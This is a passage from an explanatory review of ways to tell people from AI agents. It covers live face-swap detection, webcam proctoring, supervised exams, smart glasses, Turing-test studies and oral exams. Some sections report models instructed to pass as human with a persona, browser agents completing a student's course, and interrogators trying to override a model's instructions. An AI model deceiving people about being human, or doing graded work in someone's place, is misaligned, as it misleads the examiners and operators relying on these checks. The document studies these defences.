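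*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of gestures against live face swaps. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with faces swapped in by one of two programs. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then made five to nine gestures in random order. The table shows one deepfake detector's AUC during each kind of gesture.

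| What the visitor does | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sits still | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Changes expression | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Turns or leans the head | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Covers part of the face | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Combines two actions | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The clearest is that FaceFusion's swaps were harder to detect when people covered their faces than when they sat still. This is probably because the team ran FaceFusion with a feature designed to keep hands in front of a face intact, though they did not test it with the feature off. Designers have recommended this gesture since at least 2022, and a later tool may already have made it counterproductive.

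The detector's AUC rose from 0.878 to 0.988 when averaged over all the gestures in a session. Firc and colleagues treat this as support for active challenges. Some of the gain must come from having more footage, because no single kind of gesture scored above 0.94. The researchers also did not compare the gestures with an equally long recording of someone sitting still.

Speed was a weaker signal. Visitors using their own faces met the system's requirements in a median of 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two face-swapping programs. The average delay per session gave an AUC of 0.732. The delay comes largely from the software that generates and transmits the face, so faster hardware would reduce it.

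In all 72 attack sessions, a real person sat at the computer and made the gestures. The study therefore measures protection against impersonation, not how often a check would stop an AI agent that generates the whole performance without a person present.

### Error rates of liveness checks

The international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, uses two error rates, the share of attacks that a check accepts and the share of genuine people it rejects. Firc and colleagues' complete system, which combined detectors with the gestures, accepted 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). If the sessions are treated as independent, the underlying false rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%, and the uncertainty is larger still because only six people took part. The team also discarded sessions in which someone ran out of time and did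 not count them, so the figures may leave out slow but genuine users.

At these rates, a bank that checked 10,000 new customers, 1% of them impostors, would reject about 1,100 honest people and catch 97 of the 100 impostors. Allowing retries would let many of the honest people through, but an impostor with unlimited retries would have an even chance of passing within about 25 attempts, if the attempts were independent.

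Tests on unfamiliar attacks give more erratic results. *RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) tested three publicly available liveness models on video of a physical robot face that moves its lips in time with speech. Each model was set to reject 5% of ordinary genuine frames. A small model designed for phones flagged every frame of the robot, but it also flagged 14% of frames of real people whose videos had been cropped and re-encoded in the same way as the robot's. A second model caught the robot in edited clips but missed it in a direct recording, and the third missed it in most frames of both. These last two models had separated genuine faces from fakes almost perfectly on the kind of test images they were built for.

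Current robot faces are plainly not human, and Chen and Xu conclude that the models that caught this one reacted to its odd looks. They could not test a realistic robot, so their result is little evidence of how these models would perform against one. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on a standard test collection and still fail completely on something new.

### Whether the signal comes from the sensor

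If software on the visitor's device supplies the video in place of the camera, the liveness model may be judging footage that no camera recorded. Firc and colleagues point out that the ISO standard does not cover this substitution. It covers things presented to the camera, such as photographs and masks. Buyers therefore cannot learn from a product's results under the standard how well it handles substituted video.

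Motion-sensor checks have the same weakness because they assume that the readings an app receives are genuine, as *ActReal* (2026) points out. Uzun and colleagues (2018) assumed that an attacker might control the phone completely. They therefore advised against relying on extra sensor data to prove that a video is real, and based rtCaptcha's security on the fresh puzzle and the deadline.

Fraunhofer HHI suggests cryptographic markers that verify where content came from and that nobody has altered it. A camera that signed its footage would give good evidence that the video came from that camera, even if the visitor's computer were compromised. It would not show what the camera was pointing at. In what Chen and Xu call a RoboFake, the deception happens in front of the lens, so no pixels are edited. The signature would still help, because an attacker would need a physical object in front of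 a physical device for every attempt, which is much harder to scale than software.

### Whether the person did the task

Suppose a survey company uses a camera to check that each respondent is human. A registered panel member looks into a genuine camera, the software detects her pulse, and she turns her head when asked. She then has an AI agent fill in the questionnaire. Every measurement was correct, but the company receives machine-generated answers from a verified human.

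This is a relay, and better biometrics don't affect it. Suppose an operator is 99% sure that the signal comes from a living person. If it does, the operator is 95% sure that it comes from the right camera, and if both are true, 80% sure that this person did the task. The probability that all three are true is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 75%. A detector that made a tenth as many mistakes would raise the 99% to 99.9% and the total to 76%, while raising the 80% to 90% would bring the total to 85%.

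Uzun and colleagues excluded attacks in which a live person solves the challenge while software overlays the victim's face, because needing a person each time would not scale. That assumption is sensible for thieves trying to enter thousands of accounts, but it fits surveys and exams badly, where the person with the right face is the one who wants to cheat and is willing to sit in front of the camera once.

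Binding improves when the person's body delivers the answer. In rtCaptcha the visitor speaks the solution, so face, voice and answer arrive in one recording. An operator could similarly ask for spoken replies to the real questions. The recording would be good evidence of who gave the answer but not of who thought of it, because a person can read a chatbot's text aloud. Measuring throughout the task, as webcam supervision of exams does, makes the check cover all of the work, but the person could still get help from outside the picture.

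### Who gets rejected, and what they give up

Camera-based pulse measurement depends on light reflected from the skin, and darker skin reflects less of it. Fan and colleagues describe skin tone and lighting as long-standing difficulties for the method. In their own avatars, the pulse was weaker wherever skin tone or warm light reduced the green light reflected. They could still recover it for the darkest skin type they tested, but they were adding a signal of their choosing, which is easier than finding one in a stranger's webcam video. To learn whether a check rejects darker-skinned visitors more often, an operator has to count rejections separately for each group. The trial by Firc and colleagues can't show this because its six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group.

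Tests that rely on gestures or speech exclude some people. Someone with a stiff neck, facial paralysis or limited use of the hands may be unable to make the requested movement, and speech software may not understand a person with a speech impairment. An irregular heartbeat spreads the pulse signal over several frequencies, so a test that relies on one clear peak could miss it. A phone fixed to a wheelchair hardly moves when its owner touches the screen, just like a phone controlled by software. Retries do not help much, because the person fails for the same reason each time. A website can offer another route, such as a video call with an employee, but attackers will use that route too if it is easier.

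Bodily signals also raise privacy concerns that puzzles do not. A user can change a stolen password, but not a face or an iris. A pulse identifies a person poorly, but it is health information, and a site that measures it collects more than it needs to decide whether someone is there. People may reasonably want to hide their pulse, and *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* (2025) describes methods that suppress or alter it in a face video without visibly changing the picture, partly to protect privacy. A pulse check could reject a visitor who used such a method.

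The privacy risk depends on what the operator wants to know. A site that only needs to know that a person is present can delete the recording after deciding, but one that needs to know that each account belongs to a different person has to keep data to compare new users with. rtCaptcha, for example, matched each new user's face and voice against those of existing users. The more useful the check is against people with several accounts, the more faces and voices a thief could steal.

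## Physical presence and supervised exams

An operator can require a person's physical presence, rather than only observing them by camera, by setting a task that must be done in a particular place or that involves a physical act software cannot perform alone. Better models do not directly weaken this reliance on embodiment, because improved reasoning does not let an agent walk into a room. However, a person who wants to cheat can show up and may then leave the thinking to an agent. A physical check can therefore be strong evidence of who is present but weak evidence of who does the work.

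Physical checks differ mainly in how much of the task they cover. The weakest only confirms that a visitor is using a genuine phone or computer. A webcam follows the candidate's face through a whole exam, and a second camera adds the desk and hands. In a supervised room, the examiner also controls the computer, the furniture and access to the room. Most of the evidence on these checks comes from exams, because candidates have strong reasons to cheat and examiners keep records.

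### Genuine hardware

Device attestation lets a website confirm that it is connected to a real device. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected chip. When the device connects, the website sends it a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with a statement about the device, such as whether its operating system is unmodified. The website, or a service run by the manufacturer, then checks the signature. A program in a data center imitating a phone has no such key, and a signature copied from an earlier visit does not match the new number.

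The signature shows only that the hardware is genuine, so an agent that operates a browser on its owner's laptop passes. Some devices, such as the small security keys people use to log in, sign only after somebody touches a sensor. The touch is good evidence that something pressed the sensor at that moment, but, as with Reddit's fingerprint idea, an agent can do everything that follows.

Attestation is still useful against large numbers of fake visitors, since each needs a physical device or access to one. An examining body could also use it to confirm that a candidate's computer is running unaltered exam software. It would wrongly reject some people who have old phones or have replaced the operating system.

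### Supervision through a webcam

Remote proctoring uses webcam, microphone and screen monitoring to supervise an exam taken elsewhere. Software marks suspicious moments, and a person may review them. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes a controlled test of one such system at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Thirty computer science students took a test resembling one they had already sat. Six had agreed to cheat using technical methods they chose themselves, and they could plan together. Five more acted nervously to test whether the system would mistake nervousness for cheating, and the other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

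Proctorio gives each recording a suspicion score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as head movements, sound and computer use. In a test with 30 students, six of whom cheated, it flagged nobody. Six staff members who did not know which students had cheated then reviewed the recordings. They caught one of the six cheats and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

Six cheaters are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, since a system that catches 40% of cheaters would miss all six about one time in 20. The researchers then used their knowledge of who had cheated to try to build a scoring profile to expose each one, but they failed for three of the six. The recordings apparently held no usable trace of what those three students had done, so better scoring of the same data would not have helped.

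The human reviewers also depended on the software. They watched a recording in full only if the software had scored it above 30, and spot-checked those scored 20 or below, so a cheater the software missed was also likely to get less human attention. Reviewers found whole recordings too boring to concentrate on and started clicking through the marked moments instead.

If an examining body had the reviewers' error rates and 50 of its 1,000 candidates cheated, it would catch about eight of them and suspect about 40 honest candidates, so five in six suspicions would be wrong. The rates could differ a lot in a larger trial. The Twente students were also more skilled with computers than most candidates, which probably made them harder to catch.

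Most participants believed that proctoring would deter cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compared proctoring to a placebo that works because people believe in it. This deterrent effect weakens as candidates learn how rarely the system catches cheaters.

A second camera, placed to the side, would address one of the reviewers' complaints, that a laptop camera does not show what a candidate does below the chest. Its fixed view would also be better than the room videos students were supposed to film before starting, in which several moved the camera too fast or left out the desk. But it would do little against the methods used at Twente, which were digital, and it would double the footage for reviewers who already struggled to watch it.

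### What score differences can show

Researchers have also measured the effect of supervision indirectly, by comparing scores with and without it. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) reviews this evidence to judge a widely publicized case at Brown University. It cites a 2020 study by Dendir and Maxwell of 648 students in two online courses that introduced webcam proctoring and otherwise hardly changed. Average scores with proctoring were 10 to 20 percentage points lower than in earlier, unsupervised groups.

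Cheating can explain such a drop only if it was very common or very effective. If cheating raised a student's score by 30 points, a third to two-thirds of the students must have cheated to produce the whole drop. Some of the drop may come from the stress of being watched or from differences between the terms, so the Brown analysis treats the figure as a deliberately generous upper benchmark for the effect of unsupervised conditions alone.

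A larger study of the pandemic period seems to suggest the opposite. Chan and Ahn compared unsupervised online exams with supervised in-person exams taken by the same students, roughly 2,000 people in 18 courses. They combined the results in a meta-analysis, treating each course as a separate study. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.59, and the researchers concluded that cheating was either rare or ineffective.

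A correlation is a poor detector of cheating, however. If every student gained ten points online, it would not change at all. Suppose instead that a share *p* of students cheat, that each gains *g* standard deviations, and that cheating is unrelated to ability. A correlation that would have been *r*₀ among honest students then becomes

*r* = *r*₀ / √(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*g*²).

If cheating raises the scores of three students in ten by a full standard deviation, a correlation of 0.65 falls to 0.59. An analyst who sees only the 0.59 cannot tell whether cheating lowered it. Weaker students probably do most of the cheating, which would make it easier to detect, but the data also predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show what a chatbot adds.

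Webcam supervision may matter less when little is at stake. In *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, 74 people took an intelligence test under webcam supervision and 152 took it without, all for a fixed payment regardless of score. Supervision had no significant overall effect, though the unsupervised participants did slightly better on memory and slightly worse on reasoning and speed. Three supervised participants (about 4%) visibly cheated, mostly by taking notes or photographing the screen. The researchers concluded that supervision is crucial for memory tests, where cheating is easy, and less critical for complex tasks. The second conclusion will become less reliable for high-stakes tests, because test-takers with an incentive to cheat can now have an AI model do the reasoning.

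### AI use under supervision

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) offers better evidence on AI, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which students can easily give to a chatbot, with problems that involve graphs, which are harder to hand over. It tracks the difference in average log response time between the two kinds from before ChatGPT's release to well afterwards. Anything that made students faster at mathematics in general would affect both kinds and so cancel out.

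Once ChatGPT was available, students in unsupervised assessments sped up on the word problems relative to the graph problems by between 6.5% and 16.3%. In supervised assessments, the difference in speed between the two problem types stayed flat. The two settings had followed parallel trends before ChatGPT, so differences between their students are unlikely to explain the result.

The study can detect AI use in a population but cannot identify which students used it. A 10% fall in average completion time could mean that a few students finished almost at once or that many saved a little time. The lack of a fall under supervision is also consistent with a small amount of undetected cheating, particularly by students who took care not to answer quickly.

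Few researchers have tried to find individual cases of AI-assisted cheating in exam records. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) notes that most work on online exams looks for suspicious physical behavior, and that nobody knows how many students use the AI tools that developers now sell specifically for cheating. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2026) studied 52 first-year students in a programming course at a Turkish university, who took their exam in person with a supervisor in the room. Even so, the study labeled 23 of them (44.2%) high-risk because their exam logs showed enough suspicious events, such as copying text or leaving the exam window.

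These labels are not proof, since a student can leave a window by accident. Akçapınar then tried to predict them from students' activity on the course website in the first eight weeks of the semester. The best model was right for 38 of the 52 students (73.1%), compared with 29 if every student had been called low-risk. Choosing five predictors out of 27 with so few students also risks fitting chance patterns. The 44.2% of students labeled high-risk is the more important figure, because it suggests that a supervisor in the room gives limited protection if candidates work on computers that let them open other programs.

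### Agents that take the whole course

A student who asks a chatbot for an answer still has to read the question and copy something down, but a browser agent can do both. Online courses run on learning platforms, which are ordinary websites with a login. Once a student has logged in, an agent in the same browser can work through the readings, videos, multiple-choice quizzes, essay boxes and discussion boards page by page. The survey pages that Rilla and colleagues gave to nine agents had many of the same elements, and every agent could complete them.

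In this kind of relay, a student logs in to their own account and an agent then does the semester's work. The platform has checked who enrolled, but not who reads the pages. Attestation would not help because the laptop is genuine, and a CAPTCHA at login would only test the student, who is present at that moment.

The logs that Akçapınar used are poorly suited to this case. People copy text and leave the exam window when they consult a chatbot in another window, but an agent working inside the page reads the question and types the answer there, so it needs to do neither. Implausible speed or the process evidence described earlier may reveal the agent, but only until someone adapts it.

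Automatic text detectors are no substitute for supervised exams. The Brown analysis cites a 2023 test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which overall accuracy was below 80% and about half of AI-written texts went undetected after someone edited them or paraphrased them by machine.

A course can avoid relying on any of these if part of the grade comes from a supervised exam. The exam does not stop an agent from doing the coursework, but it limits how much that coursework can raise the grade of a student who has learned nothing. The teacher can also compare the two results. Excellent essays and a failed exam give the teacher reason to question the coursework, but they don't prove that an agent did it, because test anxiety or a final that was harder than the earlier work can produce the same pattern. The Brown analysis focuses on how large such effects could be.

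England's exam regulator has reached a similar view of school coursework. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (November 2026) told exam boards that it was increasingly hard to establish whether unsupervised work, especially extended writing, was entirely the student's own. Ofqual will propose changes to the coursework in history and the three English subjects at A level, the exams students in England take at 18.

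### What the examining bodies decided

The accountancy body ACCA, which has more than 500,000 students, stopped selling most home sittings of its on-demand exams in November 2025 and extended the change to its scheduled exams four months later. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were outpacing the available safeguards, as quoted in The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that ACCA said AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point".

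The exception for countries without an exam center covers few students, since ACCA has centers in more than 90 countries. ACCA voids the result if a candidate using the exception takes the exam in a different country from the one on the booking. One qualification, a diploma in sustainability, is still examined remotely everywhere. The law firm also lists medical need as a ground for a remote exam, but ACCA says in its own guidance that it will meet such needs at its centers.

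The Law School Admission Council had reasons besides cheating for moving its test to centers. Krinsky reports that most of the few candidates who could not finish the test because of technical or other problems were taking it remotely, and that the move should also mean fewer delayed results. Neither benefit depends on how many remote candidates cheat. The council presents the change as one layer of security and calls in-center testing "not a panacea".

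The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) allows few exceptions to in-person testing. Candidates can apply to test at home if they have a medical need that a test center cannot meet, or if they prove that they live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from a center (Krinsky, *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*). A human supervisor watches these candidates live, under tighter security than before. The council decides case by case, and its decisions are final (LSAC, *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions*). These exceptions limit the risks of remote testing to a small group that the council can watch closely, but they also give organized cheats a reason to seek exemptions.

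Other exam bodies have kept more home testing. GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?* reports that the GRE and the GMAT, which graduate and business schools use for admissions, still had at-home versions in 2026. The GMAT's owner gives accessibility as a reason. *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure, fair* (Dalrymple, 2026) argues that several layers of security can give candidates more choice without damaging trust in results. Dalrymple works for PSI, a company that delivers exams and so has a commercial interest in this argument.

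The two sides weigh access and security differently, and both lack published evidence. An examining body could give the same candidates a remote test and a supervised one a few weeks apart, then look for those whose scores drop sharply on the supervised one. Without such a study, outsiders cannot tell whether ACCA reacted to widespread AI cheating or to a smaller problem it expected to grow. For a licensing exam, caution is easy to defend even with little evidence, because an unqualified accountant can do more harm than an inconvenient trip to a test centre.

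### Why a supervised room is stronger

In an exam room, staff establish who is present by comparing each candidate with an identity document at the door. The room also provides good evidence of who did the work, because the candidate stays in view, writes on the examiner's paper or computer, and has no personal device within reach. Remote proctoring is meant to do the same, but the candidate owns the room and the computer, so most of what the examiner sees depends on equipment the candidate controls.

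A stronger AI model does not by itself defeat a supervised exam, because somebody still has to bring the model into the room. A human hired to take the exam has to appear in person under a false name. An attacker also cannot make thousands of attempts, because each one needs a seat, a fee and a date.

Impersonation remains possible in supervised exams. FindLaw quotes a Chinese student who described businesses openly offering stand-ins to take the LSAT, and a test-security executive who said that cheating rings photograph exams with hidden cameras, both in exam centers and online. *Unis are going back to in‑person exams* (Jha, 2026) reports that the University of Sydney opened an investigation in June 2026 into allegations that people had used miniature cameras to record and distribute exam content. A leaked exam harms later candidates even if nobody at the original sitting received help.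 Examiners can reduce the damage by giving different questions at different sittings.

Devices are a larger problem than stand-ins in the English school exams, which most students sit in supervised halls. *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), Ofqual's count for summer 2025, lists 5,025 proven cases of student malpractice, of which 2,225 (44.3%) involved phones or other communication devices. Exam boards penalized 4,735 students, or 0.3% of the total. Bringing a phone into the room is itself an offense, so the figures do not show how many students used one to get answers. They also leave out anyone the supervisors missed. Only 100 cases were for plagiarism with AI, but teachers reported growing AI misuse in coursework that year, so the number is probably small because such misuse is hard to prove.

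### Smart glasses

Glasses with a built-in camera and a link to an AI model can read an exam paper and show answers to the wearer. In a controlled test at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2025, answers from one pair earned 92.5% in an undergraduate exam, which would have placed them in the top five of more than 100 students, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026). Urbanski and Peters (2025), in *L(V)LMs Compromising the Integrity of in-Person Exams*, found that publicly available models still answered standardized exam questions accurately from poor images, though less accurately than from clear ones. These results measure the quality of the answers, not how often a supervisor would notice the glasses.

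Thomas Corbin, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, thinks exam supervisors will rarely notice candidates using AI glasses. Deakin University's *The exam hall may not save assessment from AI* (2026) presents his argument, made with Sue Sharpe and Phillip Dawson, that AI can be kept out of a room only if using it is separate from the student's own activity and leaves a visible trace. A phone meets both conditions because a candidate has to take it out and look down at it, while glasses meet neither because the wearer keeps looking at the exam paper. The article acknowledges that wearable AI is neither widespread nor very capable yet, though people bought seven million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in 2025.

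Known cases are still few, and staff have found most of them by luck. Times Higher Education reports that the University of Auckland disciplined a student for taking AI glasses into a test, and that staff caught an applicant to a Taiwanese medical school because the frame of their glasses was giving off heat. Corbin thinks such reports are a small fraction of the actual cases. The caught cases alone can't confirm or refute this, because there would be few of them whether few people cheated this way or many did and nearly all got away with it.

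Supervisors do not have to catch a student reading an answer if the exam bans AI glasses outright, as it can ban phones. Jeon (2026) reports that a teaching assistant inspected each student's glasses during a midterm at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in Seoul in April 2026. HKUST's staff guide, *Wearable AI Devices in Examinations* (2026), lists signs to look for, such as thick arms, lenses, charging contacts and indicator lights. Inspection will work as long as AI glasses look different from ordinary ones, but manufacturers have strong commercial reasons to remove the difference.

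Ofqual has told exam boards to have staff trained to spot wearable devices by the summer of 2027, and warned that they "cannot rely on invigilators alone". Radio shielding might help, because glasses that send pictures to a distant model need a connection, but it would not stop a device that runs a capable model itself.

In Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn*, Corbin suggests that if examiners cannot detect worn AI, the answer may be to stop holding exams. The evidence so far does not support going that far. A student with undetectable glasses can defeat a supervised exam, but can also hand a take-home essay or an online course to an AI with no special equipment and no risk of a search. Abolishing exams would therefore remove the assessment that is harder to cheat on. The better argument against exams is that they may measure the wrong things.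 A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) calls "going analogue" a poor test of students' skills.

### What the room costs

In August 2025, 26,559 people took the LSAT, 39% of them remotely, so about 16,200 sat in centers. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* reports that the Law School Admission Council aimed to offer more than 32,000 places in centers for August 2026. That is nearly twice as many as candidates used a year earlier. The fee rose from $248 to $253, which the council describes as less than inflation, but candidates also pay for the journey.

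ACCA sets its rule by country, regardless of travel distance within each one. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* quotes students who counted one center in Northern Ireland and none in Devon and Cornwall, and another who faced a 280-mile round trip. The LSAT's distance exemption would have helped that student only if the journey took more than three hours each way. Accountancy candidates take a series of exams and may have to repeat the trip for each. Some of the students who wrote to the magazine still believed that cheating had been common and blamed the cheats for the change.

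Disabled candidates may need equipment, breaks or a quiet room that only some centers can provide, and people with weakened immune systems may be unable to sit in a crowded hall at all. Kilian (2026, *No Room for Flexibility*) accepts that the LSAT's security problem is real but worries about applicants who already face many hurdles to law school. An exemption helps such people only if they can collect the documents and apply before the deadline.

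Searching for hidden devices can conflict with students' religious dress and medical needs. Corbin asks what a supervisor should do about a Muslim student's headscarf, which could cover an earpiece, or a student's hearing aids. Prescription smart glasses raise the same problem, because a candidate may need them to read the paper. Banning all electronics would exclude candidates who depend on them, but examiners can prepare for some of these cases by inspecting medical devices privately before the exam and lending ordinary magnifiers or headphones.

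### Robots

All these physical checks rely on software being unable to act in the physical world without a person. Robots make that less true, but they weaken some checks much more than others.

A check that requires only a touch is weak. Phone makers have long used mechanical fingers to test touchscreens, and a device needs no intelligence to press a sensor on command. A touch therefore shows that a physical object was present, but not that a person was, though faking it still costs an attacker money for each device. A robot typing on a real keyboard would also produce genuine hardware signals, although an attacker with one laptop and a browser agent has little reason to use one.

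Webcam supervision is less secure than it looks when software supervises alone. Some liveness models failed to detect Chen and Xu's robot face, which a human supervisor would stop at once. Realistic robot faces would make this problem worse.

To take a supervised exam, a robot would have to walk in, match a photograph, sit among other candidates and write for hours without attracting notice. Even if somebody built one, it would be worth using only if it were cheaper than a human stand-in or a pair of smart glasses. The near-term danger is a real candidate with a hidden device.

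## Live conversation, account history and vouching

A supervised room only works for people who can get to it. Most websites and survey panels have to judge strangers remotely, and they can use social context, meaning what other people can observe about a visitor. The three kinds of evidence are a live conversation with someone who tries to judge whether the visitor is human, an account history that others can check, and vouching by people the operator already trusts.

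Live conversation can distinguish people from agents only while agents are worse at talking than people. Account history depends mainly on the time it takes to build an account, and vouching on the honesty and judgment of whoever vouches. Better models therefore threaten conversation more directly than the other two methods.

### Five minutes with a stranger

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. The interrogator chatted with the person and the machine at once for up to five minutes, and both tried to seem human. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games, in which an interrogator guessing at random would be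 right half the time.

Two of the AI models played under two sets of instructions. The plain version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona version also told it to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a control.

| Witness | Instructions | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
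|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | Plain | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing the model. Off-the-shelf agents may not try to pass. When Xu and Malkin gave surveys to browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys not meant for them.

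Since the interrogator had to choose one witness, every win for the machine was also a false rejection of a real person. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators would have done much better by reversing their verdicts, so they must have noticed some difference between the witnesses and misread it. Jones and Bergen attribute this to people comparing a witness with their own idea of how humans and machines talk. A model can fit their idea of a human better than a real stranger does.

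More time did not help in a second experiment with 205 Prolific workers, where every game lasted 15 minutes and the conversations were nearly three times as long. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%.

The interrogators mostly made small talk and often judged by writing style. They were more accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Familiarity with chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy. Interrogators had no practice and no reward for being right, so trained staff might do better. But tricks that exploit a model's faults don't test conversation much, and they stop working once a developer fixes those faults.

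A website would have a harder job than these interrogators, because it sees one visitor at a time and has no known human for comparison. In a study of this two-party setup by Jannai and colleagues, cited in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players recognized the bots only 60% of the time, and those bots ran on models that are now years old.

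### Local knowledge

People who share a background can ask about things an outsider would not know. The students in Jones and Bergen's study, who could quiz each other about lunch spots on campus, picked LLaMa with its persona as the human in 45% of games, compared with 65% for the Prolific workers. They still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69% of the time. The researchers had given the models the current course list, and an attacker who knew where the test would take place could do the same.

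Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has relatively little training data and whose everyday spoken form differs markedly from the written language. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in 36 games with Finnish participants, who could ask anything they liked and took between 30 and 100 minutes. They had the model write its own instructions so that the result wouldn't depend on their skill at writing prompts. Seventeen judges identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

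Segersven and Henttonen decided beforehand that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This standard is easy to meet in a small study. The judges were right in 17 of 33 decided games, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%, and the result does not rule out a modest human advantage.

The judges' accuracy varied with the reasons they gave. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 as chance, judgments based on language scored −0.35. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but the model wrote it fluently. Judgments based on questions about the known limits of AI models scored 0.29, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and those based on questions about memories, tastes and feelings scored 0.14.

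Some specialized communities may still be better at spotting a model. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A more capable model may close this gap. Tests of insider knowledge also reject genuine people. In earlier games of the same kind, Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority, so a site that relied on cultural fluency could turn away immigrants and their children while letting the model in.

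### Voices and faces in an interview

A spoken conversation gives the judge more to go on. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for speech, human evaluators were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models tested as judges averaged 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. An operator checking visitors this way would therefore still need to pay people to do it.

People who expect fakes also begin to doubt real recordings. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a listening study, 1,768 participants judged genuine recordings less accurately than most kinds of generated speech. Those who rated themselves as computer experts scored only about four points higher than the rest. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants labeled 82 of 390 genuine videos (about one in five) as fake. An interviewer who made the same errors would wrongly suspect many honest applicants.

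Both of those studies used recordings, whereas an interviewer can react to what the other person does. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes software that tracks where a caller looks during a two-person video call. In tests with two programs that generate faces live, it classified 82.5% of cases correctly. If that rate held for both fake and real callers, and ten of 1,000 applicants were impostors, the software would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 173 honest applicants. The researchers warn that it could also misclassify people with a squint or with social differences that affect eye contact.

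All of these figures concern whether the voice or face is genuine, but a genuine applicant can still read out answers that a model wrote.

### Oral exams

In an oral exam, the examiner asks students to explain and defend their work without trying to establish who produced it. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of a workshop on computing courses, describes this as robust to how the student made the submitted work. A student who had an AI write the project and then studied it until they understood every decision would pass. That may be acceptable to a teacher who wants to know what the student has learned, but not to a survey researcher who wants the respondent's own opinion.

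Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos introduced oral exams in a New York University course on AI products after finding that many students who had handed in good written analyses could not explain a single decision in them. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) reports that a voice agent examined 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 the following spring, asking each about their own project and then about a case from the course. The exams averaged 22 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second. Three AI models graded each transcript separately, then revised their grades after reading each other's reasons.

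Using a program as the examiner removes the main practical objection to oral exams, that the examiner's hours grow with the number of students. A single examiner would need 500 hours to test 1,000 students for half an hour each. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that an automated exam of that size would cost about $3,400, compared with roughly $25,000 for two human graders.

But the cheaper exam is weaker evidence about outside help. The agent at first treated five seconds of silence as a dropped call and interrupted students who were thinking. The researchers raised the limit to 15 seconds, which still disturbed people, and plan to use 30. Honest students need that time to think, but it is also plenty of time for a hidden model to supply an answer. To deter this, students had to record themselves by webcam and microphone. In the spring group, the agent identified each student by a personal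 link, which the student could forward to someone else, so the recording also had to tie the session to the student. The field report had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often a student with hidden help would have passed.

Predictable questions are another weakness. The researchers told the agent to pick one of eight cases at random, but for the first several days it picked the same case in six of seven exams, so students could have warned each other. Choosing the case with ordinary code fixed this, and in the spring no case came up in more than 22% of exams.

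In each group, about two-thirds of survey respondents agreed that the exam had tested their understanding, but 83% in the first group and 63% in the second found it more stressful than a written exam. Some students with anxiety found the agent easier to face than an ordinary exam. Some international students knew the material but struggled to express it in English under pressure, so a student who did all the work can still give a stumbling answer.

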